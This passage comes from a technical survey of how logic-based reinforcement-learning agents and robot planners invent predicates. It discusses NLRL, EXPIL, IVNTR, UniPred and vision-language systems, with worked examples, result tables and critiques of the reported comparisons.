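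These two effects explain the agent's score almost exactly. Of the 25 random moves in the starting state, 12 put one block on another, so the first useful move takes about 2.1 attempts. The second takes one attempt, because two good moves are available and their combined support exceeds 1. The third takes about 1.4. The total is 4.5 steps, which gives a return of about 0.91. Jiang and Luo measured 0.910, and the best possible return is 0.940.

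They then tested the trained agents on new arrangements and larger numbers of blocks, without retraining:

| Test | NLRL | Neural network | Random play | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSTACK, training | 0.937 | 0.940 | −0.807 | 0.940 |
| UNSTACK, top two blocks swapped | 0.936 | −0.940 | −0.827 | 0.940 |
| UNSTACK, 7 blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| STACK, training | 0.910 | 0.940 | −0.292 | 0.940 |
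| STACK, 7 blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | −0.973 | 0.880 |
| ON, training | 0.915 | 0.920 | −0.837 | 0.920 |
| ON, 7 blocks | 0.844 | −0.980 | −0.980 | 0.860 |

The network is slightly better in training but fails almost everywhere else. Part of the difference comes from the input. The network received the grid position of each labelled block. Training used only four blocks, so the inputs for the fifth, sixth and seventh were always zero. NLRL received hand-chosen relations that don't depend on labels. The results show that rules over well-chosen relations carry over to new cases. Jiang and Luo did not run NLRL without the invented predicates, so we can't tell from these results how much those predicates contributed.

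Their other task, cliff-walking, suggests that an invented predicate can contribute nothing. The agent has to cross a 5 × 5 grid without stepping off a cliff. It knows its coordinates and the order of the numbers from 0 to 4. NLRL learned two rules for going down:

```
0.561  down() :- pred(X), last(X).
0.411  down() :- current(X,Y), last(X).
```

The definition of pred(X) is "some number is zero, and the agent is in column X". Some number is always zero, so pred(X) is true whenever the agent is in column X. The agent therefore learned the rule "go down in the last column" twice, once directly and once using pred.

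The policy's more serious flaw is that the rule for going right also holds in the last column, with a weight of 0.990, so the agent wastes about half its moves there bumping into the wall. From the top right corner, it earned 0.809 out of a possible 0.920. A reader can see the cause in the printed rules after working out that pred is redundant.

### What a definition can add

Take the three UNSTACK rules and replace each invented predicate with its definition. One rule remains:

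`move(X,Y) :- on(X,Z), on(Z,W), top(X), isFloor(Y).`

Logicians call this *unfolding*. It recommends the same moves as before, and both helper predicates are gone. The five STACK rules also collapse into one, after removing a duplicate condition:

`move(X,Y) :- on(Y,A), on(A,B), top(Y), on(X,F), isFloor(F), top(X).`

The original policy, with its invented predicates, has 15 atoms, counting heads, and this one has 7, so the invented predicates made the STACK policy worse by Cropper and Morel's measure. But every rule that NLRL printed has exactly two atoms in its body, and a learner with that restriction needs invented predicates because two atoms over the supplied predicates cannot express all six conditions.

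Any invented predicate can be unfolded in this way as long as its definition doesn't lead back to itself. If the predicate has several rules, unfolding each use of it produces one copy of the surrounding rule for each alternative, which is how inv turns back into four grandparent rules. A rule that uses inv ten times would unfold into 1,024 rules. A non-recursive definition can therefore make a policy much shorter, and may let the learner find a policy it would otherwise never reach, but longer rules could express the same distinctions without it.

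A *recursive* predicate appears in its own definition, and this changes what the rules can express. Take "above", in the sense of being anywhere higher in the same column:

```
above(X,Y) :- on(X,Y).
above(X,Y) :- on(X,Z), above(Z,Y).
```

X is above Y if it is directly on Y, or if it is on some block that is above Y. These two rules work for columns of any height. Without recursion, a learner needs one rule for blocks one level apart, another for blocks two levels apart, and so on. Three rules are enough for four blocks, but no finite list covers every case if the number of blocks is unlimited.

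To see why, suppose the longest rule in the list has m atoms. Take two columns much taller than m and look at blocks far from both the floor and the top. A chain of at most m "on" atoms cannot link two blocks more than m levels apart. A rule that leaves out the link can't distinguish blocks in the same column from blocks in different columns, so it will also classify a block as "above" one in the other column. Non-recursive invented predicates don't help, because they unfold into a list of this kind. Cropper and colleagues make the same point with the task of finding the last element of a list, which takes two rules with recursion and one rule per length without it.

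When there are several columns, an agent in the ON task could use "above" to clear only the one where the block it needs is buried. NLRL could not have invented this predicate in these experiments, because Jiang and Luo allowed each invented predicate only one rule. A recursive definition needs at least two, one for the base case and one for the recursive step. The same limit rules out inv, which needs one rule for mothers and one for fathers. This problem didn't show up in the tests because every ON test began with a single column, where the agent can keep moving high blocks to the floor.

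Even a recursive definition computes the truth of new atoms from the truth of old ones, so it cannot distinguish two states whose primitive atoms have the same truth values, such as the two Getout states that only has_key could distinguish.

### Inventing predicates while acting

*Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of invented predicates grow while the agent acts, whereas NLRL's designers declare in advance how many the agent may invent. The agent learns rules that predict how each action changes the facts, rather than learning a policy directly. An off-the-shelf planning algorithm then uses these predictions to choose actions.

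The model has three kinds of rules. *Abstractions* define invented predicates, *dynamics* rules add facts to the state, and *constraints* remove them. If A is the set of facts that the rules add and D the set that they remove, the predicted next state is

Sₜ₊₁ = (Sₜ \ D) ∪ A,

that is, the old state without D and with A. Any fact that no rule mentions stays as it was. The agent starts with no rules and repeats three steps:

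1. It predicts which facts the next action will add and remove.
2. It carries out the action and compares the prediction with what happened.
3. It deletes rules that predicted changes which did not occur, and builds new rules for changes that it failed to predict.

The program invents predicates while the agent builds new rules. It picks a metarule whose head matches the unexplained change and tries to fill in the body with known facts. If no known fact matches part of the body, the program makes that part a new predicate and looks for its definition in the same way. This continues until every definition is built from supplied predicates or reaches a maximum depth. Before adding a predicate, the program checks whether an existing one has the same definition and, if so, reuses it.

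Crespo-Fernández and colleagues report results for Lava Crossing, a task in which the agent has to reach a goal without walking into lava. The task comes from MiniHack, a collection of small worlds based on the computer game NetHack. The program invented a predicate that amounts to "moving", used it in the rule for changing position, and then used it to define "moving into lava", which predicts death. One of the metarules, P(X,Y) :- Q(X,Y), R(Y), restricts a relation by adding a property, the kind of step that leads from "moving" to "moving into lava".

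On a 10 × 10 grid, the model settled at 43 rules by step 23: 28 abstractions, 13 dynamics rules and 2 constraints. The agent failed in its first episode but reached the goal in every later one. A PPO agent with a pretrained image network first succeeded in episode 129 and began to converge around episode 300. The researchers also state that the model worked on a 100 × 100 grid without further learning, though they give no scores. The claim is plausible because the rules describe relations between neighbouring cells and don't include the size of the grid.

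The comparison with PPO gives little evidence about the value of invention, because the logical agent was given facts about objects, a relation for adjacent cells and a planner, while PPO had to learn from rewards what to do with its input. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that a logic-based learner should be expected to win on grid worlds. A comparison with their own agent without invention would be more informative, but they don't report one. Their account of how the model grows comes from a single run, and their method assumes a deterministic, fully observable world.

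They also prove that the search is complete, meaning that the algorithm will find a correct set of rules if the metarules and the depth limit allow one. The final model may also contain other rules, because the agent deletes a rule only when it makes a wrong prediction. A rule for a situation that never came up stays in the model even if it is wrong.

People still choose the metarules and assign a type to each primitive predicate. Every chain of definitions must end in supplied predicates within a fixed depth, so the 28 abstractions, like NLRL's, can in principle be unfolded into those predicates. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues describe their current approach as "hand-engineered domain encoding" and suggest using neural networks to learn the primitive predicates too. In Lava Crossing, the agent could invent "moving into lava" after one death because the facts it received already distinguished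 lava from ordinary floor.

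## Inventing predicates from measured distances and directions

When the supplied facts omit a distinction that the policy needs, the learner requires a new primitive predicate whose truth it computes directly from the state, because a definition built from those facts cannot restore the distinction. Measurements can provide such predicates. For example, designers can supply a function for the distance between two objects and let the learner find out which distances matter.

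*EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) extends NUDGE by dividing distance and direction into intervals and treating each interval as a candidate predicate. It keeps the candidates that match the choices of an agent that already plays the game. It then searches for action rules, joins intervals into broader predicates, and learns a weight for each rule by playing.

### From recorded play to candidate predicates

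The process starts with a *teacher*, usually a trained neural network, which plays the game while a program records each state and the action taken. Sha and colleagues randomly selected 800 of these state-action pairs for each action. Their version of Getout has three actions (left, right and jump), so they selected 2,400 pairs in total. Each recorded state contains the objects present and their horizontal and vertical positions. EXPIL takes this information directly from the game, without an object detector.

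A *reference range* turns a measurement into a predicate. For example, `Dist_[0.04,0.05)(enemy, player)` is true if the distance between the enemy and the player is at least 4% of the maximum distance but less than 5%. For Getout, the researchers used 100 distance ranges and 90 direction ranges of 4 degrees each. This gave more than 800 candidate predicates relating the player to the key, the door and the enemy.

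Where the designer of closeby picks one distance by hand, EXPIL spaces the ranges evenly, and the recorded actions determine which of them survive.

### Necessity and sufficiency

For each action, EXPIL splits the recording into S⁺, the states in which the teacher took that action, and S⁻, the states in which it did something else. If r(s) is the truth value of a predicate in state s, its two scores are

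necessity = (1/|S⁺|) Σ r(s), summed over the states in S⁺,

sufficiency = (1/|S⁻|) Σ (1 − r(s)), summed over the states in S⁻.

For an action such as jumping, necessity is the share of the teacher's jumps during which the predicate was true. Sufficiency is the share of the states where the teacher did not jump in which the predicate was false.

This example uses ten invented states from a game in which distances run from 0 to 10. The teacher jumped when the enemy was at a distance of 0.6, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 or 2.4, and did something else when it was at 2.3, 2.7, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.2.

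| Enemy distance | True in jump states | True in other states | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 9 to 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 to 3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0 to 2 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0 to 10 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

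A useful predicate needs reasonably high scores for both sufficiency and necessity, because a range can get a perfect score on one only because it is never true (9 to 10, for sufficiency) or always true (0 to 10, for necessity). EXPIL selects single ranges by their necessity scores and deals with sufficiency later, when it joins them.

*Neural-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, by Sha, Shindo and colleagues, had already used these scores in 2023 to classify images. The positive examples were pictures showing a certain pattern, and the system could combine "two blue objects" and "two red objects" into "two objects of the same colour". The journal version, *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, renamed the scores P-Measure and N-Measure.

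Narrow ranges rarely score well on necessity. A distance falls into exactly one range, so the scores of all the distance ranges for a pair of objects add up to 1 as long as both objects are present. With 100 ranges, the average is 0.01. In Getout, only 15% to 25% of the candidates scored above 0.01, depending on the action, and 0.9% to 1.7% scored above 0.1, the level at which Sha and colleagues consider a candidate promising.

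This cut-off can remove useful ranges before EXPIL joins them. Suppose the teacher jumps equally often at every enemy distance from 0 to 0.2. Each of the 20 ranges then has a necessity of 0.05, and a strict cut-off of 0.1 removes them all, although together they cover every jump. Four ranges, each five times as wide, would each have a necessity of 0.25, and all would pass. The number of ranges, which the designers choose, can therefore determine whether the agent finds a predicate for "close".

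Both scores measure agreement with the teacher, not whether an action was good. If the teacher habitually jumps near the door for no reason, a short distance to the door will score well as a condition for jumping. EXPIL uses reward only in the last step, when it learns the rule weights.

### Searching for rules and joining intervals

EXPIL lengthens rules one atom at a time, much as NUDGE does, but compares them with the teacher's recorded actions instead of a neural policy's probabilities. It uses the same formulas to calculate necessity and sufficiency for whole rules, and keeps the rules with the highest necessity.

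The resulting rules are narrow. One may recommend jumping when the enemy is at 0.04 to 0.05 and another when it is at 0.05 to 0.06. EXPIL can define a new predicate that is true whenever the body of at least one rule in a group is true, which logicians call a *disjunction*. From n rules, the number of possible disjunctions of two or more is

2ⁿ − n − 1,

because there are 2ⁿ subsets, of which n contain a single rule and one is empty. (The paper prints the whole expression as an exponent, which would give one half for every n.) Three rules allow 4 disjunctions, ten allow 1,013, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰.

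EXPIL avoids most of this search by joining only rules that have the same objects and the same measurement. It starts with the whole group and repeatedly removes the rule whose removal raises sufficiency the most. In the invented example, it would start with the three ranges between 0 and 3 and remove the range from 2 to 3, which would raise sufficiency from 0.6 to 1.0 and lower necessity from 1.0 to 0.8. For a group of 100 rules, this takes only about 5,000 comparisons.

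It can also remove the wrong range. Because the ranges don't overlap, removing one raises sufficiency by its share of the other states, however many jumps it covers. The procedure therefore removes a range that covers 30% of the jumps and 10% of the other states before one that covers 1% of the jumps and 9% of the other states. EXPIL discards groups whose necessity falls too low, but it doesn't look for a better order of removal.

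Once it has a set of rules, EXPIL gives them random weights and trains these by actor-critic learning, as NUDGE does.

### An enemy at distance 0.04 to 0.08

Sha and colleagues print one of the predicates that EXPIL invented for Getout. Without the argument for the game state, it reads:

```
InvP1 :- Dist_[0.04,0.05)(enemy, player).
InvP1 :- Dist_[0.05,0.06)(enemy, player).
InvP1 :- Dist_[0.06,0.07)(enemy, player).
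InvP1 :- Dist_[0.07,0.08)(enemy, player).
```

InvP1 is true when the enemy is between 4% and 8% of the maximum distance away. As a definition it works like "parent" in the family example, except that the predicates it combines did not come ready-made from a designer. Four of the rules for jumping use it:

| Rule | Conditions for jumping, besides InvP1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | the key is absent, and the enemy is in direction 0 to 4 degrees |
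| 2 | the enemy is in direction 4 to 8 degrees |
| 3 | the key is absent, and the door is in direction 184 to 188 degrees |
| 4 | the door and the enemy are both in direction 184 to 188 degrees |

The researchers interpret InvP1 as a safe distance for jumping over the enemy. Unlike a hand-written closeby, InvP1 is false at a distance of 0.02, perhaps because the teacher usually jumped earlier, so the recording contained few jumps from that close. If the player ends up on the ground right next to the enemy, none of these four rules selects jumping.

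The directions near 0 and near 184 degrees are on almost opposite sides of the player, which fits a game played mostly along a floor. Rule 3 specifies the direction of the door but not of the enemy, so it supports jumping even if the enemy is behind the player. The rule may have scored well anyway because a teacher that has picked up the key heads for the door and mostly meets enemies on the way.

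### Results in three games

Sha and colleagues tested EXPIL on NUDGE's three logic games: Getout, Loot and 3Fishes (which they call Threefish). They compared it with PPO and with a version of NUDGE without the task-specific predicates. The scores are average rewards per game.

| Game | Random play | NUDGE without task predicates | PPO | EXPIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getout | −22.5 | −26.1 | 3.8 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
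| Loot | 0.6 | −0.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Threefish | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

In Getout, EXPIL plays about as well as people do. In Threefish, it scores highest of the trained agents, but its score is only about a third of the way from random play to human play. In Loot, PPO scores slightly higher than EXPIL, contrary to the paper's general claim that EXPIL outperforms neural agents. The table doesn't report the spread between runs, so the difference of 0.2 may be noise.

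To make the comparison with NUDGE fair, the researchers withheld the task-specific predicates from every agent, but NUDGE cannot invent predicates, and the paper does not say which ones it had left. Its scores, below random play in two games, show how badly a logic policy does without suitable predicates, not that invented predicates are better than hand-written ones. When Delfosse and colleagues tested NUDGE with hand-written predicates, it scored 17.9 in Getout and 5.7 in Loot, above EXPIL in both. These numbers come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the invented predicates provide most, but not all, of the benefit of hand-written ones.

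The comparison with PPO is also incomplete, because the paper does not report how well the teacher played. If the teacher played better than the PPO baseline, part of EXPIL's lead in Getout may come from the teacher's good examples.

The settings and the sizes of the learned policies also differ between games:

| Game | Direction ranges | Distance ranges | Interval predicates in the rules | Joined predicates in the rules | Rules |
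|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getout | 90 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 27 |
| Loot | 8 | none listed | 32 | 6 | 101 |
| Threefish | 10 | none listed | 20 | 5 | 59 |

If "none listed" means that EXPIL used only directions in Loot and Threefish, the fish agent had the direction of the bigger fish but not its distance, which could help explain its modest score. Narrow predicates also have the drawback of requiring many rules. EXPIL has 101 for Loot, while NUDGE's most selective version needed 8.

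### "Zero background knowledge"

Sha and colleagues list distance and direction as background knowledge when they describe their experiments, although they write in their conclusion that EXPIL beats its baselines "with zero background knowledge". The designers also supplied the identity and position of every object, the number of ranges for each game, a teacher that could already play, and a predicate called NotExist, which is true if an object is absent.

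In Getout the key disappears when the player picks it up, so NotExist(key) serves the same purpose as has_key. Sha and colleagues say that Getout and Loot in particular require NotExist. In those games, then, a person still supplied one of the distinctions the policy depends on, but as a more general predicate.

EXPIL reduces the designer's work, so the paper's phrase "less background knowledge" is accurate. EXPIL uses the same distance and direction functions in every game, whereas a designer who writes predicates by hand may need three different versions of "left of" for three games.

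The measurements still limit what EXPIL can invent. For example, distance and direction can't distinguish an approaching enemy from a retreating one in the same place. Velocity would, but someone would have to add it as a measurement. Sha and colleagues suggest time, weight and temperature as further measurements.

### How many intervals a policy needs

Finer intervals let rules follow a neural policy more closely. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) turns a trained network into an ordered list of rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. For rules that compare continuous variables with thresholds, he proves that the disagreement with the network shrinks in proportion to 1/B, where B is the number of intervals per variable, so halving the disagreement requires doubling B. The loss of return shrinks at the same rate.

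The number of rules can grow much faster. Suppose the right action depends on whether x + y is greater than 1. The boundary between the two actions is then a slanted line, and rules that compare x and y separately with fixed thresholds can only approximate it with a staircase. With d variables, the number of rules needed for a slanted boundary grows at least as fast as Bᵈ⁻¹. Doubling B halves the bound on the error, but doubles the number of rules for two variables and multiplies it by eight for four.

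Measuring objects relative to each other can help more than using finer intervals. In DoorKey, a grid world with a key and a locked door, Garrido-Merchán learned nine relational rules on an 8 × 8 grid. The rules achieved returns of 0.947 on a 6 × 6 grid and 0.988 on a 16 × 16 grid, while decision trees that used absolute coordinates scored zero on both. The result supports using relations between objects, such as EXPIL's distances and directions. It does not show whether an agent could have invented those relations, because Garrido-Merchán took his predicates from a fixed vocabulary.

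### Learning thresholds by gradient descent

EXPIL chooses among fixed interval edges. The agents in *Deep Inductive Logic Programming meets Reinforcement Learning* (Bueff and Belle, 2023) instead learn numeric thresholds together with the rules, from reward and without a teacher.

Each continuous variable x starts with several ranges of equal width. For a range with lower bound l and upper bound u, the agent computes two truth values:

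above(x) = σ(c(x − l)) and below(x) = σ(c(u − x)).

Here σ is the sigmoid function and c determines how steep it is. If c = 10 and x = 0.6, "x is above l" has a value of σ(1) = 0.73 when l = 0.5 and σ(2) = 0.88 when l = 0.4. Because the truth value changes smoothly with the bound, the gradient of the reward objective shows which way to move the bound. Moving the edge of one of EXPIL's ranges slightly would usually change nothing, because the distance in a given state would still be in the same range.

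The agent also has to learn which bounds belong in a rule. It gives each atom a *membership weight* m between 0 and 1, and an atom with truth value v contributes the factor

1 − m(1 − v)

to the product for the rule's body. If m is 0, the factor is 1 and the atom has no effect. If m is 1, the factor is v and the atom counts in full.

Bueff and Belle tested this on Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. With four ranges for each of the four variables, the agent averaged 290.3 out of a possible 300 over its last 100 episodes. One of its two rules for moving left was:

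`left() :- CartPos < 2.82, PoleAngle > −0.06, PoleAngleVeloc > 0.08.`

The cart-position atom has a membership weight of 0.81, and the other two have weights above 0.95. In the standard version of Cart Pole, an episode ends when the cart is 2.4 units from the centre, so the condition on the cart's position is practically always true. Such a condition does no harm, so the gradient does little to remove it.

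Lunar Lander, where the agent steers a spacecraft onto a pad, was harder. A score of 200 counts as a successful landing, but the agent whose rules the paper prints averaged 162.1 (standard deviation 110.9), and the average over five runs stayed around 100. The choice of initial ranges had a large effect, so designers still influence the result even though training can move every bound. Bueff and Belle suggest that the moving bounds may have made learning harder, because the meaning of "x is above l" changes while the agent is learning when to use it.

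Training was also slow. On Cart Pole, the logic agent took about 10,800 seconds to converge, compared with about 2,170 for a neural network trained with the same algorithm, soft actor-critic. The logic agent did much worse with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, never scoring more than 22.

These agents adjust thresholds on variables that someone else chose. The researchers also gave one version the sine of the pole's angle, because the simulator's equations use it. This made no significant difference on Cart Pole, where that version averaged 294.7.

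Later work has moved away from evenly spaced ranges. Shindo and colleagues, who include three of EXPIL's authors, use a small neural network that takes the offset between two objects and returns a truth value, but they supply the predicates' names and the rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) still generates candidate predicates from measurements, and uses them to learn skills from demonstrations. It clusters the relative features that recur while objects are at rest with respect to each other, and turns each cluster into a candidate predicate. The boundaries then follow the demonstrations, so a recurring relation isn't split just because it crosses the edge of a fixed range.

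## Learning predicates for robot planning

Robotics researchers have developed ways to learn new primitive predicates, sometimes directly from camera images. Their robots learn a symbolic model of what each action changes and use it to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, rather than learning a logic policy from reward. This work is still relevant to logic policies because both approaches need primitive predicates that capture the right distinctions.

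The robots start with a set of *skills*, such as picking up a block or pressing a button. The symbolic model describes each skill with an *operator*, which lists the atoms that must be true beforehand and the atoms that the skill makes true or false. Li, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning*, give an example that amounts to this:

```
Grasp(robot, target)
  needs:    HandEmpty(robot), HandSees(robot, target)
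  adds:     Holding(robot, target)
  removes:  HandEmpty(robot), HandSees(robot, target)
```

*Bilevel planning* first uses the operators to find a sequence of skills and then chooses their numerical values, such as the angle of the grip. If no values work, the planner tries another sequence. A missing predicate therefore slows planning. Without HandEmpty, the planner may try a sequence in which the robot picks up a second block while still holding the first, and it rejects that sequence only after testing many grips.

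### Keeping the predicates that help the planner

Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, use this cost to select predicates. They keep a predicate if it makes planning succeed or run faster. Measuring this directly would take too long, because every candidate set would need newly trained networks and many full planning runs. Their program estimates planning time from demonstrations instead. If a symbolic plan has n actions and the demonstration has n*, the estimated probability that the robot can carry out the plan is

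(1 − ε) ε^|n − n*|, with ε = 0.00001.

The formula assumes that the demonstrations are nearly as short as possible, so a much shorter plan has probably skipped something. The program starts with the predicates that describe goals and keeps adding the candidate that most reduces the estimated planning time.

In one example, the robot has to stack b2 on b3 and b1 on b2, but b4 is on top of b2. If nothing else is in the way, the shortest real solution takes six actions.

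| Predicates added | What the plan does | Actions | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | stacks the blocks without picking them up | 2 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Holding | picks up b2 from under b4 | 4 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Holding, NothingAbove | picks up b4, then b2 while still holding b4 | 5 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Holding, NothingAbove, HandEmpty | puts b4 on the table first | 6 | almost 1 |

The formula uses only the length of the demonstration, so an impossible plan with six actions would score as well as the correct one.

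The program uses a small grammar to list the 200 simplest candidates. The grammar contains the goal predicates and comparisons between one feature of an object and a threshold, such as "the block's size is at most 0.5", and it can add "not" and "for all" to them. Only the threshold comparisons are new primitive predicates. NothingAbove is a definition ("no block is on this one"), and Holding requires little invention because each block's features already include a number indicating whether the robot has grasped it.

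Silver and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with more objects than in training and a limit of 10 seconds per plan. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task | Learned predicates | Hand-designed predicates | Goal predicates only | Predicates selected for accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing blocks along a line | 98.6 | 98.4 | 39.6 | 98.4 |
| Building towers | 98.4 | 98.6 | 3.2 | 19.0 |
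| Painting and storing objects | 100.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fastening with tools | 96.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 26.2 |

The last column shows results for a more common method, which adds predicates until the model predicts the effects of actions correctly. In the tower task, Holding and the goal predicates are enough for correct predictions on the training data, so the method stops before it adds HandEmpty. The planner then wastes time on impossible plans.

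The selected predicates also depend on the planning algorithm. With the usual search heuristic, learned and hand-designed predicates did about equally well in the tower task. With another heuristic, the planner examined 122 nodes on average with the learned predicates and 3,883 with the hand-designed ones. The program had left out the standard predicate "clear" and added "not on any block", which suited that heuristic better. So a predicate may be selected because it helps a particular search, even if a person would see no need for it.

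Learning took about 2.8 hours in the tower task, compared with under two minutes when people supplied the predicates. The researchers also generated the demonstrations with a planner that used hand-designed predicates. People could record demonstrations another way, but these experiments don't show learning in a domain where nobody had yet worked out good predicates.

### Learning a valuation function from what actions change

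A threshold on one feature cannot express "the robot can see the target", which depends on the positions and directions of two objects. Li and colleagues' system, IVNTR, uses a neural network as the valuation function for each new predicate. No one labels the states in which the predicate is true, so the system derives its training labels from guesses about how each skill affects the predicate: +1 if the skill makes it true, −1 if false and 0 if unchanged.

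For a skill marked +1, the network should return 0 before the skill and 1 after it. For −1 the order is reversed, and for 0 the two outputs should match. A bad guess leads to contradictory labels. For example, suppose the system guesses +1 for both Gaze and Grasp. In the demonstrations, the robot grasps an object right after gazing at it, so the state in between is labeled 1 because it follows Gaze and 0 because it precedes Grasp. However long it trains, the network can do no better on those two labels than return 0.5, which gives an average cross-entropy error of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the guess is +1 for Gaze and −1 for Grasp, the labels agree, and the network can learn something like HandSees.

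With M skills there are 3ᴹ − 1 guesses, not counting the one in which nothing changes. That is 80 for four skills and 59,048 for ten, and each guess requires training a network. IVNTR starts with guesses in which one skill has an effect and adds more effects one at a time. It favours branches where the error is high for skills marked 0, since those skills probably do change the predicate. From the networks with low error, it then selects a set using Silver and colleagues' planning criterion.

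Li and colleagues used 500 demonstrations per task, or 2,000 for the two tasks in which a robot has to move platforms and climb them. The success rates below are for test tasks with more objects than in training.

| Task | Hand-designed planner | IVNTR | Best other learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing satellites at targets | 100.0% | 93.2% | 34.8% |
| Stacking pairs of blocks | 100.0% | 82.0% | 24.0% |
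| Measuring several people's temperature | 100.0% | 88.4% | 2.4% |
| Climbing to measure | 81.6% | 65.6% | 0.7% |
| Climbing to move an object | 82.0% | 53.2% | 2.0% |
| Engraving blocks so that they fit | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.0% |

The engraving task represents each block as a cloud of 1,024 points, for which thresholds would be hard to write by hand. The grammar method scored zero on the other five tasks, including a version of block stacking, although it had solved 98.4% of Silver and colleagues' tower tasks. On a real four-legged robot with an arm, IVNTR's average success rates on the two climbing tasks were 77.8% and 54.6%, close to the 83.3% and 59.2% of an expert's hand-built planner.

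In another test, the researchers gave the system the correct effects of the hand-designed predicates, so that it only had to train the networks. Success at block stacking fell from 82.0% to 62.8%. The search had apparently found predicates more useful to the planner than the hand-designed ones. But the learned predicates have names like P2_1, so people have to work out what they mean.

### Asking a language model to guess the effects

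*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of this search with guesses from a language model. Its system, UniPred, gives GPT-4o the list of skills, the supplied predicates and some demonstrated action sequences. GPT-4o proposes new predicates and their effects, and UniPred trains a network on each proposal, as IVNTR does. UniPred then gives GPT-4o a score based on the network's error, and GPT-4o revises its guesses. For camera images, the networks use features of each detected object from DINOv3, a pretrained vision model.

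| Task | IVNTR success | UniPred success | IVNTR learning time | UniPred learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 94.0% | 95.2% | 5,130 s | 1,222 s |
| Stacking pairs of blocks | 73.2% | 81.6% | 12,939 s | 4,104 s |
| Fastening with tools | 100.0% | 100.0% | 45,167 s | 11,779 s |

UniPred learned three to four times as fast as IVNTR. UniPred's higher success rate at block stacking is less certain, because IVNTR scored 82.0% on that task in the original IVNTR paper.

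When Wang and colleagues removed the names of the skills and of the supplied predicates from GPT-4o's prompt, success hardly changed (91.9% instead of 92.3%), but learning took more than three times as long. Familiar names helped GPT-4o guess sooner, and training on the demonstrations exposed its wrong guesses. When the researchers accepted its first answer without revision, success averaged 25.0% over four tasks, compared with 94.2% for the full system.

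UniPred also changes how the program selects *derived predicates*, which it computes from other predicates. In a table-cleaning task, the robot must not wipe the table until all the toys are off it. The condition is

for every toy t, not OnTable(t, table).

Picking up a toy makes the condition "no toys are on the table" true only if that toy was the last one there. The condition therefore cannot be listed as a regular effect of an operator, and the earlier selection methods cannot use it. UniPred's planner applies operators only to the basic predicates and works out the derived ones after each step. This change raised the share of simulated table-cleaning tasks solved from zero to 93.4% for UniPred and from zero to 91.6% for IVNTR. The OnTable atoms already contain the information in the derived predicate, but the wiping operator needs the predicate so that its precondition covers any number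 of toys.

### Vision-language models as proposers and judges

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can propose a predicate and judge whether it is true in a particular image. UniPred uses trained networks for the judging. Two other systems use the model for both tasks.

In *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the model writes each predicate as a short Python program. The program for Holding checks the robot's fingers and returns "false" if they are open. Otherwise, it crops the image to the robot and the block and asks the model whether the robot is holding the block. Other programs compute derived predicates from existing atoms, such as whether a block is on a plate or on top of something that is.

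The robot starts without demonstrations. It tries to solve 5 to 20 training tasks and records which skills succeed and which fail. The model uses examples of both to propose predicates that might explain the difference. At first there may be no successful plans to learn from, so the program selects predicates that help predict whether a skill will work. Once it has enough successful plans, it selects them for planning efficiency instead.

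Liang and colleagues report near-perfect success in five simulated environments, similar to that of hand-designed predicates. A hierarchical reinforcement-learning agent with the same skills did poorly after a similar amount of practice, even on tasks like those in training. A version of Liang and colleagues' system that used only object features, without images, often could not tell whether a jug was inside a coffee machine or which blocks were too heavy to lift, because the features lacked that information.

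Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, have the model propose predicate names instead of code. Their system, pix2pred, shows the model the images from a demonstration and the actions between them. The model suggests ground atoms, which the system turns into general predicates by replacing the objects with variables. To evaluate NoObjectsOnTop(table), the system puts that name into a prompt and asks the model to answer "true", "false" or "unknown", so the name takes the place of a definition. The system then keeps the predicates that help planning. With fewer than 15 human demonstrations per task, a real robot solved tasks in new rooms with different objects.

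*ExoPredicator* (2025) uses the model to propose predicates but simplifies the perception problem. It prompts the model for a few essential predicates and tells it not to propose any that can be built from others with "not", "and" or "or".

### How often the judgements are wrong

Both systems include safeguards against wrong answers. A robot's arm may hide the handle of a jug, so that one image does not show whether the gripper is holding it. Liang and colleagues therefore also give the model the previous image, the previous truth value and the last action, and pix2pred does much the same. If the last action was "pick up the jug", "true" is the more likely answer. But this information could mislead the model if the robot tried to grasp the jug and missed. Pix2pred treats "unknown" as "false", which can make the planner assume too much as well as too little. For example, if the model cannot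 tell whether the hand is empty, the planner assumes that it is full.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such errors on two tasks with real images, cleaning a table and retrieving objects from clutter. They ran pix2pred with GPT-4o and no domain-specific prompts. Pix2pred failed to propose HandEmpty and gave inconsistent labels, so they also tested versions with some of the answers supplied. The results table shows how often each method found a workable plan on held-out scenes.

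| Method | Table cleaning | Cluttered retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92.0% | 98.0% |
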